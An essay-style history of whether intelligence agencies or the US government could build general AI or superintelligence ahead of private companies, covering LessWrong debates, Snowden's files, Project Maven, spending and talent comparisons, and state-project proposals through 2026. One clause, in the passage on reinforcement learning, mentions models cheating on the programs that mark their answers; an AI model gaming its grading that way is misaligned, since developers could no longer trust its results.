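In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers described a discussion about dangerous AI with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy. The consensus was that the military would not try to prevent such AI, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first. McGinnis (2010) argued similarly in *Accelerating AI*, a law review essay, that a ban would only strengthen the worst governments. He wanted the United States to support civilian research into AI that would not endanger people. Neither the West Point group nor McGinnis claimed that the military was building dangerous AI, but if the group was right, the military had a motive to try.

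In June 2011 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson on whether the first people to build a self-improving AI would end up controlling most of the world. Hanson doubted that one team could get so far ahead of everybody else. In the thread *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (2011) on LessWrong, a forum that had grown up around Yudkowsky's writing, a commenter offered the NSA as a counterexample. Public collaboration usually wins, the commenter wrote, but a secretive organisation can get ahead and stay there if it is big and rich enough. The commenter saw Google, Apple and Facebook as milder cases because they kept some trade secrets.

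In another exchange, a commenter, probably the regular contributor Tim Tyler, went further. He suspected that if the NSA developed a superintelligence it would keep it locked up and tell no one, and he thought there was some chance this had already happened. He argued that people did not know about the agency's secret technology because the agency was so good at secrecy. Like Davis's and Molloy's arguments a decade earlier, this makes a lack of evidence fit the theory. More usefully, the commenter was sure that specialists inside the agencies understood what AI might do, but less sure that senior officers listened to them or approved the money.

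*The NSA Is Building the Country's Biggest Spy Center* (Bamford, 2012) described a huge data centre under construction at Bluffdale, Utah. Shortly afterwards, in March 2012, Mitchell Porter posted *A singularity scenario*. The post began as an idea for a novel in which devout Mormon computer scientists try to shape the values of an AI that emerges at the centre. Other members voted it down, and Porter replied by asking seriously whether the Singularity Institute or the NSA was more likely to create the first general AI.

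He thought the answer was obviously the NSA, which had billions of dollars, thousands of mathematicians with doctorates, and a mission that required it to stay first in theoretical computer science. Google, IBM, Russia's security service or a Japanese supercomputer might get there instead, he acknowledged, but he believed the NSA was well ahead of them all. He concluded that outsiders could do little more than publish their thoughts and hope that somebody inside the agency was reading. One person who replied agreed, adding only that the NSA might be too slow.

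Porter was surely right that the NSA had a better chance than the tiny Singularity Institute. But the NSA's budget and mission, his only evidence, weren't enough to put it ahead of Google. A data centre for intercepted messages is evidence that an agency can collect and store a lot of data, but not much evidence that it can build a mind. Later that year, three people at the University of Toronto made the breakthrough that set off the current boom in AI. They used two graphics cards made for computer games to train a neural network to recognise images. Google bought their company in March 2013.

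The NSA's own view of its mission is also less grand than Porter's, and does not require the agency to be the first to develop a technology. Gilbert Herrera, a later head of its research directorate, told The Record in *Gilbert Herrera, NSA* that the directorate had two jobs: to act as the agency's "eyes and ears" on research in universities and industry, and to help make sure that new technology does not take the agency by surprise.

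The best-informed objection came several years later, in Turchin's *Narrow AI Nanny*. Turchin argued that a secret government project should always be ahead of public knowledge, because it can read everything that open researchers publish without sharing anything in return. He thought the NSA or the Chinese government was the most likely to gain a decisive advantage over rivals, and expected that advantage to come from narrow AI for tasks such as surveillance or war planning.

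A reader who had worked in cryptography commented on the online version of *Narrow AI Nanny* that people in the field generally considered the NSA 20 to 30 years ahead of public research. Turchin replied that if the agency was that far ahead in AI too, it should be close to general AI, and asked why it had missed the opportunity if it wasn't. The reader saw no reason to think the lead extended to AI, because the NSA's work had depended on number theory, linear algebra and other mathematics. As far as the reader knew, the agency was still recruiting talented pure mathematicians rather than people with the programming and engineering skills to build AI systems.

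This is one person's recollection, and parts of it look exaggerated. In the cases that governments have since disclosed, the secret lead over public cryptography was shorter than 20 years: about six for the idea of public-key encryption and sixteen for the attack that IBM and the NSA kept quiet. The NSA also had some AI specialists, as its entries in the NIST contest show. But the reply does identify a gap in Turchin's argument. Reading a paper about a neural network does not give an agency the engineers and machines it needs to train one. The agencies seem to have recognised this. Around the start of 2016 IARPA, ARDA's successor, funded teams at Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and Baylor College of Medicine to map part of a rodent's brain and use its wiring to improve machine learning, in a programme worth about $100 million.

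### What Snowden's files showed

On 29 August 2013 the Washington Post published parts of the secret US intelligence budget, which Snowden had supplied. The agencies had asked for $52.6 billion for fiscal year 2013. The CIA's share was $14.7 billion and the NSA's was $10.8 billion, about a fifth of the total.

In January 2014 the paper reported on the NSA's attempt to build a quantum computer, a machine that could break most of the encryption then in use. The attempt was part of a $79.7 million research programme called "Penetrating Hard Targets", which took about 0.7 per cent of the agency's budget. Much of the work took place under classified contracts at a laboratory in College Park, Maryland. Nothing in the documents suggested that the NSA was ahead of university researchers, although it had a strong reason to try to be, since a quantum computer would be worth more to codebreakers than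 to almost anyone else.

The parts of the files that journalists published described narrower machine learning, but no project to build general AI. In 2015 The Intercept published slides about SKYNET, an NSA program that looked for al-Qaeda couriers by analysing mobile phone records from Pakistan. It used a standard method from the open literature to learn the travel and calling habits of a few known couriers, then scored millions of other people for similarity. One of the highest scorers was Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who met militants to interview them.

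Suppose someone thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the NSA had a general AI project, and a 50 per cent chance that the leaks would have exposed it if it existed. Finding no such project in these files should lower the first estimate to about 5.3 per cent. Out of 1,000 imaginary worlds, 100 would contain the project, and the leaks would expose it in 50 of those. That leaves 950 worlds with no exposure, of which 50 contain the project and 900 do not.

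The numbers are only illustrative, and the result depends heavily on how likely exposure was:

| Chance that the leaks would have exposed a project | Estimate if it was 10% before | Estimate if it was 50% before |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1% | 47.4% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 33.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 9.1% |

Unlike the agency's own silence, the silence of these files does count for something, because Snowden chose what to copy without asking the agency.

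There are reasons to put the chance of exposure below 50 per cent. Journalists published only a small part of what they had, and in December 2013 the editor of the Guardian told a parliamentary committee that his paper had used about 1 per cent of its files. The NSA keeps its most sensitive projects in separate compartments, and Snowden may not have had access to all of them. The published budget also left out the armed forces' separate military intelligence programme, so a project there could easily have gone unnoticed. On the other hand, journalists had a strong incentive to report a secret AI project. A project costing billions of dollars would have been difficult to hide in an agency with a budget of $10.8 billion, although a small team working on a seed AI could have been hidden there.

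The LessWrong essay *Snowdenizing UFAI* drew on Snowden's example to consider how leaks might affect dangerous AI projects. It called the American defence and intelligence agencies a top candidate to build general AI, and proposed that AI researchers sign a pledge to expose any unsafe project they worked on. Managers would then have to worry about every talented person they hired, which would slow a secret project even if nobody leaked anything.

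Commenters raised good objections. One pointed out that about five million Americans held security clearances, yet perhaps ten or twenty people in two decades had leaked secrets for ethical reasons, so project leaders had little to fear. Another thought the government would prefer recruits who had not signed, and would end up with a team that cared less about safety. A third expected a leak to make the governments involved speed up and hide the project better. The low rate of leaks also matters for the calculation above, because without Snowden, outsiders in 2013 would have had almost no evidence to update on.

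### Bostrom on governments, and Baum's count

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these questions to a much larger audience. He did not claim that any agency was secretly building a superintelligence. As far as he could tell, intelligence agencies were not looking very hard for promising AI projects, presumably because hardly anyone thought superintelligence was near. He expected them to look harder, and to start monitoring the leading researchers, once respected scientists said it might be near. He thought a government would then probably nationalise any project on its territory that seemed close to success, and that a powerful state might also go after projects abroad through espionage, bribery or force.

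Bostrom's argument is similar to Sandberg's in 2003 that governments respond to how powerful they believe AI to be, but it puts more weight on taking over a project than on starting one. An agency that plans to take over a project can do without its own AI researchers until quite late. It needs good intelligence about who is ahead, which is its normal business, and needs it early enough to act. Bostrom thought monitoring would be fairly easy if success required a large, visible project, and very hard if a few people could succeed with ordinary equipment.

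In 2017 Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small American research organisation, published a survey of projects that were openly trying to build artificial general intelligence. He searched the academic literature and the web, used earlier lists, and drew on what he and his colleagues already knew. He recorded each project's institution, country, size, goals, attention to safety and military links. He found 45 projects in 30 countries, most of them in companies or universities. The largest included DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, and OpenAI. He could identify military connections for only a few projects, mostly American academic groups with research grants from bodies such as DARPA and the Office of Naval Research.

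In 2020 McKenna Fitzgerald, Aaron Boddy and Baum repeated the survey and found 72 active projects in 37 countries. A larger share were in private companies than before, and military links were still uncommon.

Neither survey could rule out a secret project, because both relied on what developers had made public. The surveys also counted only developers that said they were aiming for general AI, which favoured small groups with grand ambitions over large laboratories that described their work more cautiously. They counted an academic project with a Navy grant as having a military link even if the Navy had no say in what it built. By the time of the second survey, the Pentagon's best-known AI effort was Project Maven, which used commercial companies' software to analyse drone video.

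## How companies came to lead in money, chips and researchers, 2017 to 2026

By 2017 American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. In late April of that year Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, set up Project Maven to start using AI on the video within months. According to a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article that *On the referendum #31* quotes at length, the team began with six people, none of them an expert in AI or even in computer science, and their first task was to find such experts.

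The Maven team looked first inside the Department of Defense, asking for everything it had. Jack Shanahan, the general who ran Maven, later described the search to a Stanford University class, and Steve Blank, one of the teachers, published a paraphrase. Shanahan said the department's laboratories were doing some of the best AI research in the world but had nothing that could process drone video in the near term. In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture capital company, and a Pentagon office for commercial technology suggested that he consider how much video YouTube takes in every day. The Pentagon went to Google, which owns YouTube.

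The Defense Department looked for AI of its own before it bought any, and a record of such a search is unusual. By Shanahan's account, the search turned up able researchers but no product, because the department had almost no way to get ideas from the laboratory to the people who might use them. He went on to run a Pentagon AI centre that relied on commercial partners, so he had some reason to remember the search this way. But he was generous about the laboratories, and the Bulletin article supports the rest of his account, saying that before Maven nobody in the department "had a clue" how to buy or use AI properly.

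Google's software learnt to spot objects from examples, and people first had to label more than 150,000 images by hand. The first version reached analysts in early December 2017, a little over six months after the funding arrived. It made mistakes as soon as it was used in the field. In Afghanistan it could not identify women in full-length black burkas, because the training images had not included any. The developers retrained it on new footage, in some cases every two weeks or so. The military provided the video and the analysts' corrections, which no company could have supplied.

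### Google leaves and Palantir stays

In 2018 thousands of Google's employees protested against the company's work for the Pentagon, and Google withdrew from it. A few AI engineers had asked their employer for a say in its Pentagon contracts in the 1980s, but Google's engineers got one because people with their skills were scarce.

The Pentagon lost a supplier because of their protest, but the project continued. Palantir quickly took over Google's contract, and Toh and Mullins list Microsoft, Amazon and the computer-vision company Clarifai among the others that joined. Researchers who refuse to work on a military project can stop it only if nobody else can do the work, and in 2018 several companies had software that could recognise a truck in a video.

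Palantir's contract for the Maven Smart System, the command platform that grew out of Project Maven, had a ceiling of $480 million in May 2024 and nearly $1.3 billion a year later, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense ordered that the platform become a "program of record", with its own line in the budget. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every regional command was using it by then. The CIA helped to start Palantir through In-Q-Tel, one of the company's first investors, and Palantir still owns the military's main AI platform.

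Some of the work moved into government. The think tank CSIS explains in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* that from 2022 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency handled production of Maven's computer-vision models, while another Pentagon office paid for the platform's licences. An agency can apparently take charge of narrow models that depend on its own images, but the language models in the same platform came from a company.

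### Money

Research at two companies helps explain why private money then pulled so far ahead. In June 2017, two months after Work's memo, eight researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In January 2020 a team at OpenAI, led by Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, found that a model's errors in predicting text fall along a smooth curve as its developers add computing power, data and parameters. A company could now estimate how much better its next model would predict text before paying for it, which DARPA's planners in the 1980s had no comparable way to do. The curve gave investors a reason to pay for the next model, though it did not show which abilities would appear.

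Companies' spending on computing grew very quickly. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You, puts the company's 2023 spending at $433 million. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion, more than twice DARPA's budget for the whole year. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported capital spending of about $91 billion for 2025, most of it on servers and data centres.

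The Pentagon's total for AI is harder to establish. 3DTested's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* gives $13.4 billion for 2026. The article needs checking because its headline puts Maven at $13 billion, while DefenseScoop gives $1.3 billion. However, the $13.4 billion figure matches the Pentagon's 2026 request for AI and autonomous systems combined, most of which was for drones and other uncrewed vehicles.

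| Spender | What the figure covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Capital spending, 2025 | About $91 billion |
| Anthropic | Computing, yearly rate in the third quarter of 2026 | Close to $40 billion |
| Pentagon | AI and autonomous systems, 2026 request | $13.4 billion |
| NSA | Everything, 2013 request | $10.8 billion |
| DARPA | Everything, 2026 | $4.3 billion |
| Pentagon | Maven Smart System and a related platform, 2027 request | $2.3 billion |

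The NSA's figure is old because its budget is secret and Snowden's files are the last good source on it. Even if the budget has doubled since, Anthropic's computing bill is still almost twice as large. The comparison overstates the companies' advantage a little, since they use much of their computing power to answer customers' questions rather than to train models. But a company can charge millions of customers for a model and spend the proceeds on the next one, while an agency that builds a model for itself has to ask Congress for more money.

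### Chips

*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 survey, found that companies' share of the computing power in its data rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025. The largest machine in the data, as of March 2025, was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. It had 200,000 AI chips, cost about $7 billion in hardware and needed 300 megawatts of power. El Capitan, the most powerful government machine, had about 22 per cent of Colossus's performance, and the government had bought it mainly to simulate nuclear weapons.

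The US government has tried to catch up. In October 2025 the Department of Energy announced Solstice, a machine with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. Nvidia and Oracle are building it with the department, and a contractor runs Argonne, so the government depends on outsiders even for this project.

### Researchers

In its 2026 advertisement for mathematicians, the NSA offered salaries of up to $197,200. That was the legal limit on most federal salaries that year, so the agency could not normally offer more. Some agencies may pay a few specialists more, but far less than companies do.

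The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, more than seven times the federal pay ceiling even before salary. The New York Times reported that Meta had offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years. A federal employee at the ceiling would need over 1,200 years to earn as much. John Clark's 1999 prediction that the very brightest would go where the fortunes were has held up well, at least on pay.

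Citizenship rules further shrink the pool of possible recruits. The NSA hires only US citizens, and a 1995 executive order allows foreigners only limited access to classified information, and only in exceptional cases. The think tank MacroPolo, which judged researchers' origin by where they took their first degree, found that 38 per cent of top AI researchers working at American institutions in 2022 came from China and 37 per cent from the United States. Some of those from abroad have since become citizens, but a citizen with close family in China may still have trouble getting a clearance.

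Governments have relaxed citizenship rules for secret work when they were frightened enough. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen, and for most of 1942 officially an enemy alien, while he was building the first reactor for the Manhattan Project. Even 37 per cent of the best researchers is probably more people than one project would need. Citizenship rules slow recruiting and shrink the pool of candidates, but pay is the bigger obstacle, because companies are bidding for the same citizens who could get a clearance.

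### What one team and one machine would cost

Suppose a government wanted a cluster the size of Colossus in 2025 and a research team paid at company rates. The hardware cost is the survey's estimate. The other assumptions are rough: $12 million per megawatt for buildings, cooling and power supply, $80 per megawatt-hour for electricity, 1,000 staff at $2 million a year, and 20 star researchers at $60 million each. The US defence budget is about $1 trillion.

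| Item | First-year cost | Share of the defence budget |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and other hardware | $7.0 billion | 0.70% |
| Buildings, cooling and power supply | $3.6 billion | 0.36% |
| Electricity | $0.2 billion | 0.02% |
| 1,000 staff | $2.0 billion | 0.20% |
| 20 leading researchers | $1.2 billion | 0.12% |
| Total | $14.0 billion | 1.4% |

With a cluster five times as large, the total would be about $57 billion, or 5.7 per cent. The Pentagon could provide either sum if the president and Congress wanted it to. DARPA could not, since the smaller sum is more than three times its budget, and the NSA would have to give up most of its other work. Only the state as a whole still has the billions that Franklin Poley had in mind in 2000.

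Federal pay limits restrict recruiting. At the federal pay ceiling, those 1,020 people would cost about $200 million a year instead of $3.2 billion. The government can afford the difference, but the law generally bars it from paying that money to its own employees. It could pay a contractor, to whom many of the limits do not apply, but then it would no longer be building the AI in-house. Congress could also change the law.

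The team would then have to run the machine. Meta's engineers reported in 2024 that a training run on 16,384 chips had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If faults rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 200,000 would stop about every fifteen minutes. Engineers handle this by saving their progress often and replacing failed parts automatically, and they learn how from earlier runs. The national laboratories have decades of experience running very large machines, but few of their staff have trained a frontier model, and most of the people who have are at the companies.

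### Methods that the companies keep to themselves

Computing power may not be the main thing an agency lacks, although this comparison has so far treated it that way. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, by then Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms have been the main source of recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

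A chip like those in Colossus performs up to about 10^15 operations a second, and a well-run training job gets perhaps 40 per cent of that. At this rate, 200,000 chips would finish 10^26 operations in about two weeks. El Capitan, with 22 per cent of the performance, would need a little over two months. On paper, then, the US government already owned a machine big enough to train a 2026 frontier model before Anthropic released one.

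Even with enough chips, an agency could not have matched the companies, because it did not know how to train the models. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* gives an example from Kaplan's data. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of ability. Much of the improvement came from the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever worked. Chips would not have given an agency the skill to choose the problems, write the programs that mark the answers, and stop the model from cheating.

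According to Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, an agency whose methods were a year out of date would need roughly six times as much computing power as the leaders, and one two years out of date would need 36 times as much. A training run that took the leader two weeks on Colossus would take the second agency nearly a year and a half on the same machine.

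The same trend helps an agency that does learn the methods. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, the non-profit formerly called the Singularity Institute, looks only at the most efficient model to reach each level of capability, and estimates that the computing power needed falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. At that rate, El Capitan's two months would shrink to between one and four days within a year. Unless there is a hard takeoff, an agency content with last year's model might therefore need only quite modest machines.

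The companies try to keep their methods secret, but it is uncertain how well they can. The evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic in 2026, and reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material "could accelerate other AI developers". Yet such secrets have not lasted long. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained it, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published a recipe that gave similar results. OpenAI's lead was far shorter than GCHQ's with public-key encryption. However, DeepSeek had a strong team and already knew that such a model could be built.

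All this strengthens Clark's point about talent, but for a reason he did not give. The people the companies attract now also know the old ideas that nobody has published. The secrecy also weakens Turchin's argument that a secret government project should always be ahead. Since the companies stopped publishing their best methods, an agency can no longer take the lead by reading their papers. It would have to hire the people, buy the model, or steal the files, and an American agency cannot lawfully steal from an American company.

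### When AI does the research

The talent problem might also shrink if AI could do the researchers' work. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The exact share deserves little weight because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, but the direction is clearer because METR found a speed-up by other means. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with a wide range of 1.1 to 2.9 times. Including other companies' models in the analysis lowered the estimate to 1.4 times. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80 per cent of Anthropic's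 acceleration.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", defined as AI doubling the fastest earlier rate of progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, doubts that AI is the main cause. A company whose researchers get faster has good reason to buy more chips for their experiments, and once he counts those chips, AI's share of the acceleration drops below half.

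Tadepalli's argument uses a simple formula that also fits an agency. The speed of progress is proportional to research labour raised to the power 0.55, multiplied by the computing power for experiments raised to the power 0.45. Suppose an agency has as much computing power as a leading company but a tenth of the research labour:

- It progresses at 0.1 to the power 0.55, or about 28 per cent of the company's speed.
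- To keep up by buying chips alone, it would need about 17 times the company's computing power.
- If AI makes each of its researchers five times as productive and does nothing for the company, it reaches 68 per cent.
- If AI does the same for both, it is back at 28 per cent.

The last case is the realistic one and, if anything, too favorable to the agency. The companies use their newest models internally before selling them, so their researchers get the better assistant first. Their standard terms also forbid customers from using the models to develop competing ones, although a government might negotiate an exemption or start from an open-weight model instead.

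If AI came to do nearly all of the research, most of the labour would come from copies of a model running on chips. Two organisations with the same model and the same number of chips would then have about the same amount of labour, however many people each employed. Clark's argument would be much weaker, and the pay ceiling and citizenship rules would matter much less. A state that could spend 1 or 2 per cent of its defence budget on a machine would again look like a serious competitor.

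METR's evidence does not show that AI can replace researchers, since much of it comes from tasks with clear answers. Somebody still has to decide which experiments are worth running. An agency would also need the model that does the research before it could do without the researchers, and for now the companies have it.

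## Proposals for a state-run superintelligence project, 2023 to 2026

In 1999 Jeff Davis expected a government programme to outdo civilian researchers. By 2023 AI companies had the models and most of the people who could train them, and most of those who still expected the state to control superintelligence assumed that the state would take over the companies' work.

In an early proposal, published in the Financial Times in April 2023, the British investor Ian Hogarth suggested that all work on the most powerful AI should take place in one highly secure facility, "the Island", and be illegal elsewhere. Two months later the British government put him in charge of a £100 million AI taskforce, which ministers had announced partly to give Britain its own AI capabilities. The budget was small for that purpose, since the hardware used to train OpenAI's GPT-4 had cost an estimated $780 million.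 The taskforce became an institute that tests AI companies' models.

### Aschenbrenner's "Project"

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI until 2024, when the company fired him, allegedly for leaking information. He had earlier criticised its security in an internal memo. That June he published a series of essays, and in one of them, *IV. The Project*, from *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the US government would take charge of superintelligence. He expected events to go roughly like this:

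1. By 2025 or 2026, AI beats people with doctorates at raw problem-solving and brings big technology companies more than $100 billion a year.
2. By 2027 or 2028, developers train models on clusters that cost over $100 billion, and AI agents start to automate software engineering and other office work.
3. Leading scientists, executives and officials come to agree that superintelligence is close. Something frightening makes the matter urgent, such as an AI that helps a novice make a bioweapon, or the discovery of Chinese spies inside the companies.
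4. Between late 2026 and 2028, the companies more or less voluntarily merge their efforts. A few hundred researchers move to a secure site, and Congress pays trillions of dollars for chips and power.
5. AI takes over AI research, and superintelligence arrives by 2030.

In Aschenbrenner's forecast, the best-known one of a government superintelligence project, the companies would supply the staff and the computers. He thought their relationship with the government might resemble Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's with the Pentagon, or take the form of a joint venture between the government, the AI companies and the cloud providers. He did not expect researchers to join the military payroll, but thought it was possible. In a footnote he called his plan "unprecedentedly privatized" for a weapon of mass destruction, because companies that make parts for nuclear weapons are never allowed to possess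 a finished one.

He gave several reasons why the government would have to step in. He thought no company could protect its models from a determined Chinese effort to steal them. He expected superintelligence to be the most powerful weapon in the world, and thought no chief executive should command it. He also argued that companies racing each other would find it hard to stop when safety tests looked bad, and that someone would have to negotiate with other countries or threaten them. He insisted that his main claim was a prediction, and that he normally opposed heavy government involvement in technology.

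Aschenbrenner admitted that the government was slow. In his account of the years before the Manhattan Project, officials gave Enrico Fermi only $6,000 and then ignored a British report on the bomb for months. But he pointed to February and March 2020, when the country went from dismissing Covid to shutting down, and Congress approved spending of more than a tenth of GDP within weeks.

Congress showed during Covid that it can spend quickly in a crisis, but most of that money went to households and businesses, and sending out payments is much easier than running a research laboratory. The closer precedent from 2020 is Operation Warp Speed, in which the government paid drug companies to develop and make vaccines. This was mostly procurement, since the companies kept their staff and products.

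His technical forecasts have held up fairly well. Anthropic estimates that AI now leads part of its research. His political forecast has not yet come true, though the period it covers runs until 2028. The companies signed voluntary commitments in the White House Accord of September 2026, but they have not merged, and Congress has not paid for a trillion-dollar cluster.

### A "Manhattan Project" made of contracts

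In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress on China, made a state project its first recommendation. In its *Recommendations*, the USCC asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as AI that is at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". The first half of this definition describes near-human AI, and the second half describes superintelligence.

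The commission proposed that Congress let the executive branch sign broad multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and fund them. It also proposed that the secretary of defense give AI equipment a "DX rating", which puts an order ahead of nearly everything else a supplier has to deliver. Despite its name, this is a plan to buy AI on a very large scale, and neither step would give an agency its own researchers.

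The commission did not say how much the programme should cost. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, was then an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir. Companies like Palantir would have been among the first to gain from the recommendation, though that does not make it wrong. Congress often ignores the commission's advice and had not set up the programme by December 2026.

### The argument from espionage

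*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) made the most detailed case for a national project, or at least for preparing one. It drew on a year of interviews with more than 100 people, including AI researchers, intelligence officers and former special forces soldiers. A researcher at one American company said people there often joked that the company was the leading Chinese AI lab, because spies were probably taking everything.

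They argue that a breakthrough in San Francisco might reach the Chinese military before the American one, because US law bars American agencies from spying on American companies, while Chinese agencies can try to. Some of the security specialists they interviewed, including former NSA officers, thought that if nothing changed, China would probably wait until an American company was close to superintelligence, steal its model and then sabotage its machines.

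Physical security was just as weak. The authors and former special forces soldiers toured a data centre that had cost about $2 billion. One of the soldiers thought a strike costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component, and the centre's head of security estimated that repairs would take at least six months. Many of the replacement parts come from China, and a Taiwanese company makes 70 per cent of the small controller chips that monitor servers even when the servers are switched off.

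Much of this is hard to check. The sources are mostly anonymous, the authors blacked out long passages, and they offer little public evidence for their claim that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American lab. Chinese spying on the industry is real, however, and they cite a former Google engineer who took AI trade secrets for Chinese firms.

Even if the claims about spying are correct, they are a better argument for guarding the AI companies than for replacing them with a state project. Harris and Harris themselves want better security whether or not a national project goes ahead. A state project would have to buy the same Chinese electrical transformers and Taiwanese controllers as the companies, at least at first. Putting all the best researchers and models in one place would also give a spy or saboteur a single target.

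They thought the Department of Energy should oversee a project if one department had to, because it knows about supercomputers, power and nuclear secrets. The NSA, the CIA and DARPA would help. But most of the officials and specialists they asked doubted that the government could run such a project day to day, because AI moves too fast for federal hiring and spending rules. They would limit the government to high-level supervision, plus close attention to security, whether the AI stays under control, and who can give it orders.

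Most of the money would be private too. The large cloud companies expected to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, which Harris and Harris put at almost a fifth of the federal discretionary budget. Harris and Harris suggested letting investors keep the profits from any model that was safe to sell, while the government paid for the security and oversight that investors had no reason to fund.

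### The Genesis Mission

The Department of Energy already runs the Genesis Mission, which its founders compare to the Manhattan Project. President Trump created it on 24 November 2025 with an order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025). Under the order, the department is to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers, commercial cloud services and the government's huge collections of scientific data. Researchers will use these to train "scientific foundation models", large models that specialise in a field such as materials or biology, and to build AI agents that plan experiments for robotic laboratories to carry out.

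The order gave the department 60 days to list at least 20 problems to work on, in fields such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors, and 270 days to show an early version of the system working on one of them. The order does not mention superintelligence. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the goal is to double scientific productivity within a decade.

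The term "Super Intelligence" appeared later in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), which covers 18 new research projects that brought the first year's total to 297. But by then the Trump administration was using the term for AI of every kind. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November 2026 that an executive order had directed federal agencies to use it.

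Companies supply much of the AI for the Genesis Mission. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that eleven companies had promised AI tools and computing credits worth $2.4 billion by October 2026. Nvidia offered $1 billion of this, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google also contributed. Large teams needed a private partner to apply for the mission's $293 million research competition, and companies outnumbered universities and national laboratories among the first 278 winning teams.

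The whole Genesis Mission has a budget of $5 billion, with several agencies contributing (Washenko 2026, *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*). In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending that much on computing about every six and a half weeks. In October, the Department of Energy announced $159 million for twelve larger "phase II" projects (Graham 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*). The average award of about $13 million is large for a research grant but far too small to train a frontier model.

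Genesis is for now a science programme that uses AI companies' systems, but it could become the base for something more ambitious. It gives the Department of Energy practice in training models and working with every major AI company. In December 2025, the department was also asking for ideas about "Transformational AI Capabilities for National Security", according to insideHPC's *Genesis Mission* (2025).

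### How often the government has controlled new technology

The researcher Bill Anderson-Samways compiled a list of important innovations since 1886, including the computer and the first synthetic virus. A later study used this list to work out how often the US government had controlled such innovations. It counted the government as in control if it could make at least half of the important decisions about developing and deploying an innovation. This definition could include joint projects with companies but not ordinary regulation.

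| Group | Innovations | Under US government control | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27.5 | 7.7 | 28% |
| World wars and Cold War | 15.5 | 5.4 | 35% |
| Peacetime | 12 | 2.3 | 19% |
| Cost over $1 billion, scaled to today's economy | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| Cheaper | 19.5 | 4.7 | 24% |

Because frontier AI is expensive, the study also gave the costly innovations three times as much weight. The 8 costly cases then count as 24, and the overall rate becomes (24 × 38% + 19.5 × 24%) / 43.5, or about 31 per cent. The estimate would be about 30 per cent in a new cold war with China and about 20 per cent in a mostly peaceful future.

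These numbers depend heavily on judgement calls. The list records no government control over the aeroplane, since the Wright brothers were private inventors, although aircraft makers were working for the government by the Second World War. It also records none over the decoding of the human genome, which the government largely paid for and directed. The study's reply was that the labels were only approximate and that nobody knows which stage of developing AGI will matter most. A critic answered that AI is already private by the standard applied to the Wright brothers, because the inventors of neural networks had little to do with the government. That is debatable, as the US Navy paid for Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early neural network, in the 1950s.

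Relabelling the aeroplane and the genome would raise the overall rate of government control from 28 to 35 per cent. The gap between the wartime and peacetime rates is also sensitive to labelling. If the genome counts as a peacetime innovation under government control, the peacetime rate rises from 19 to 28 per cent.

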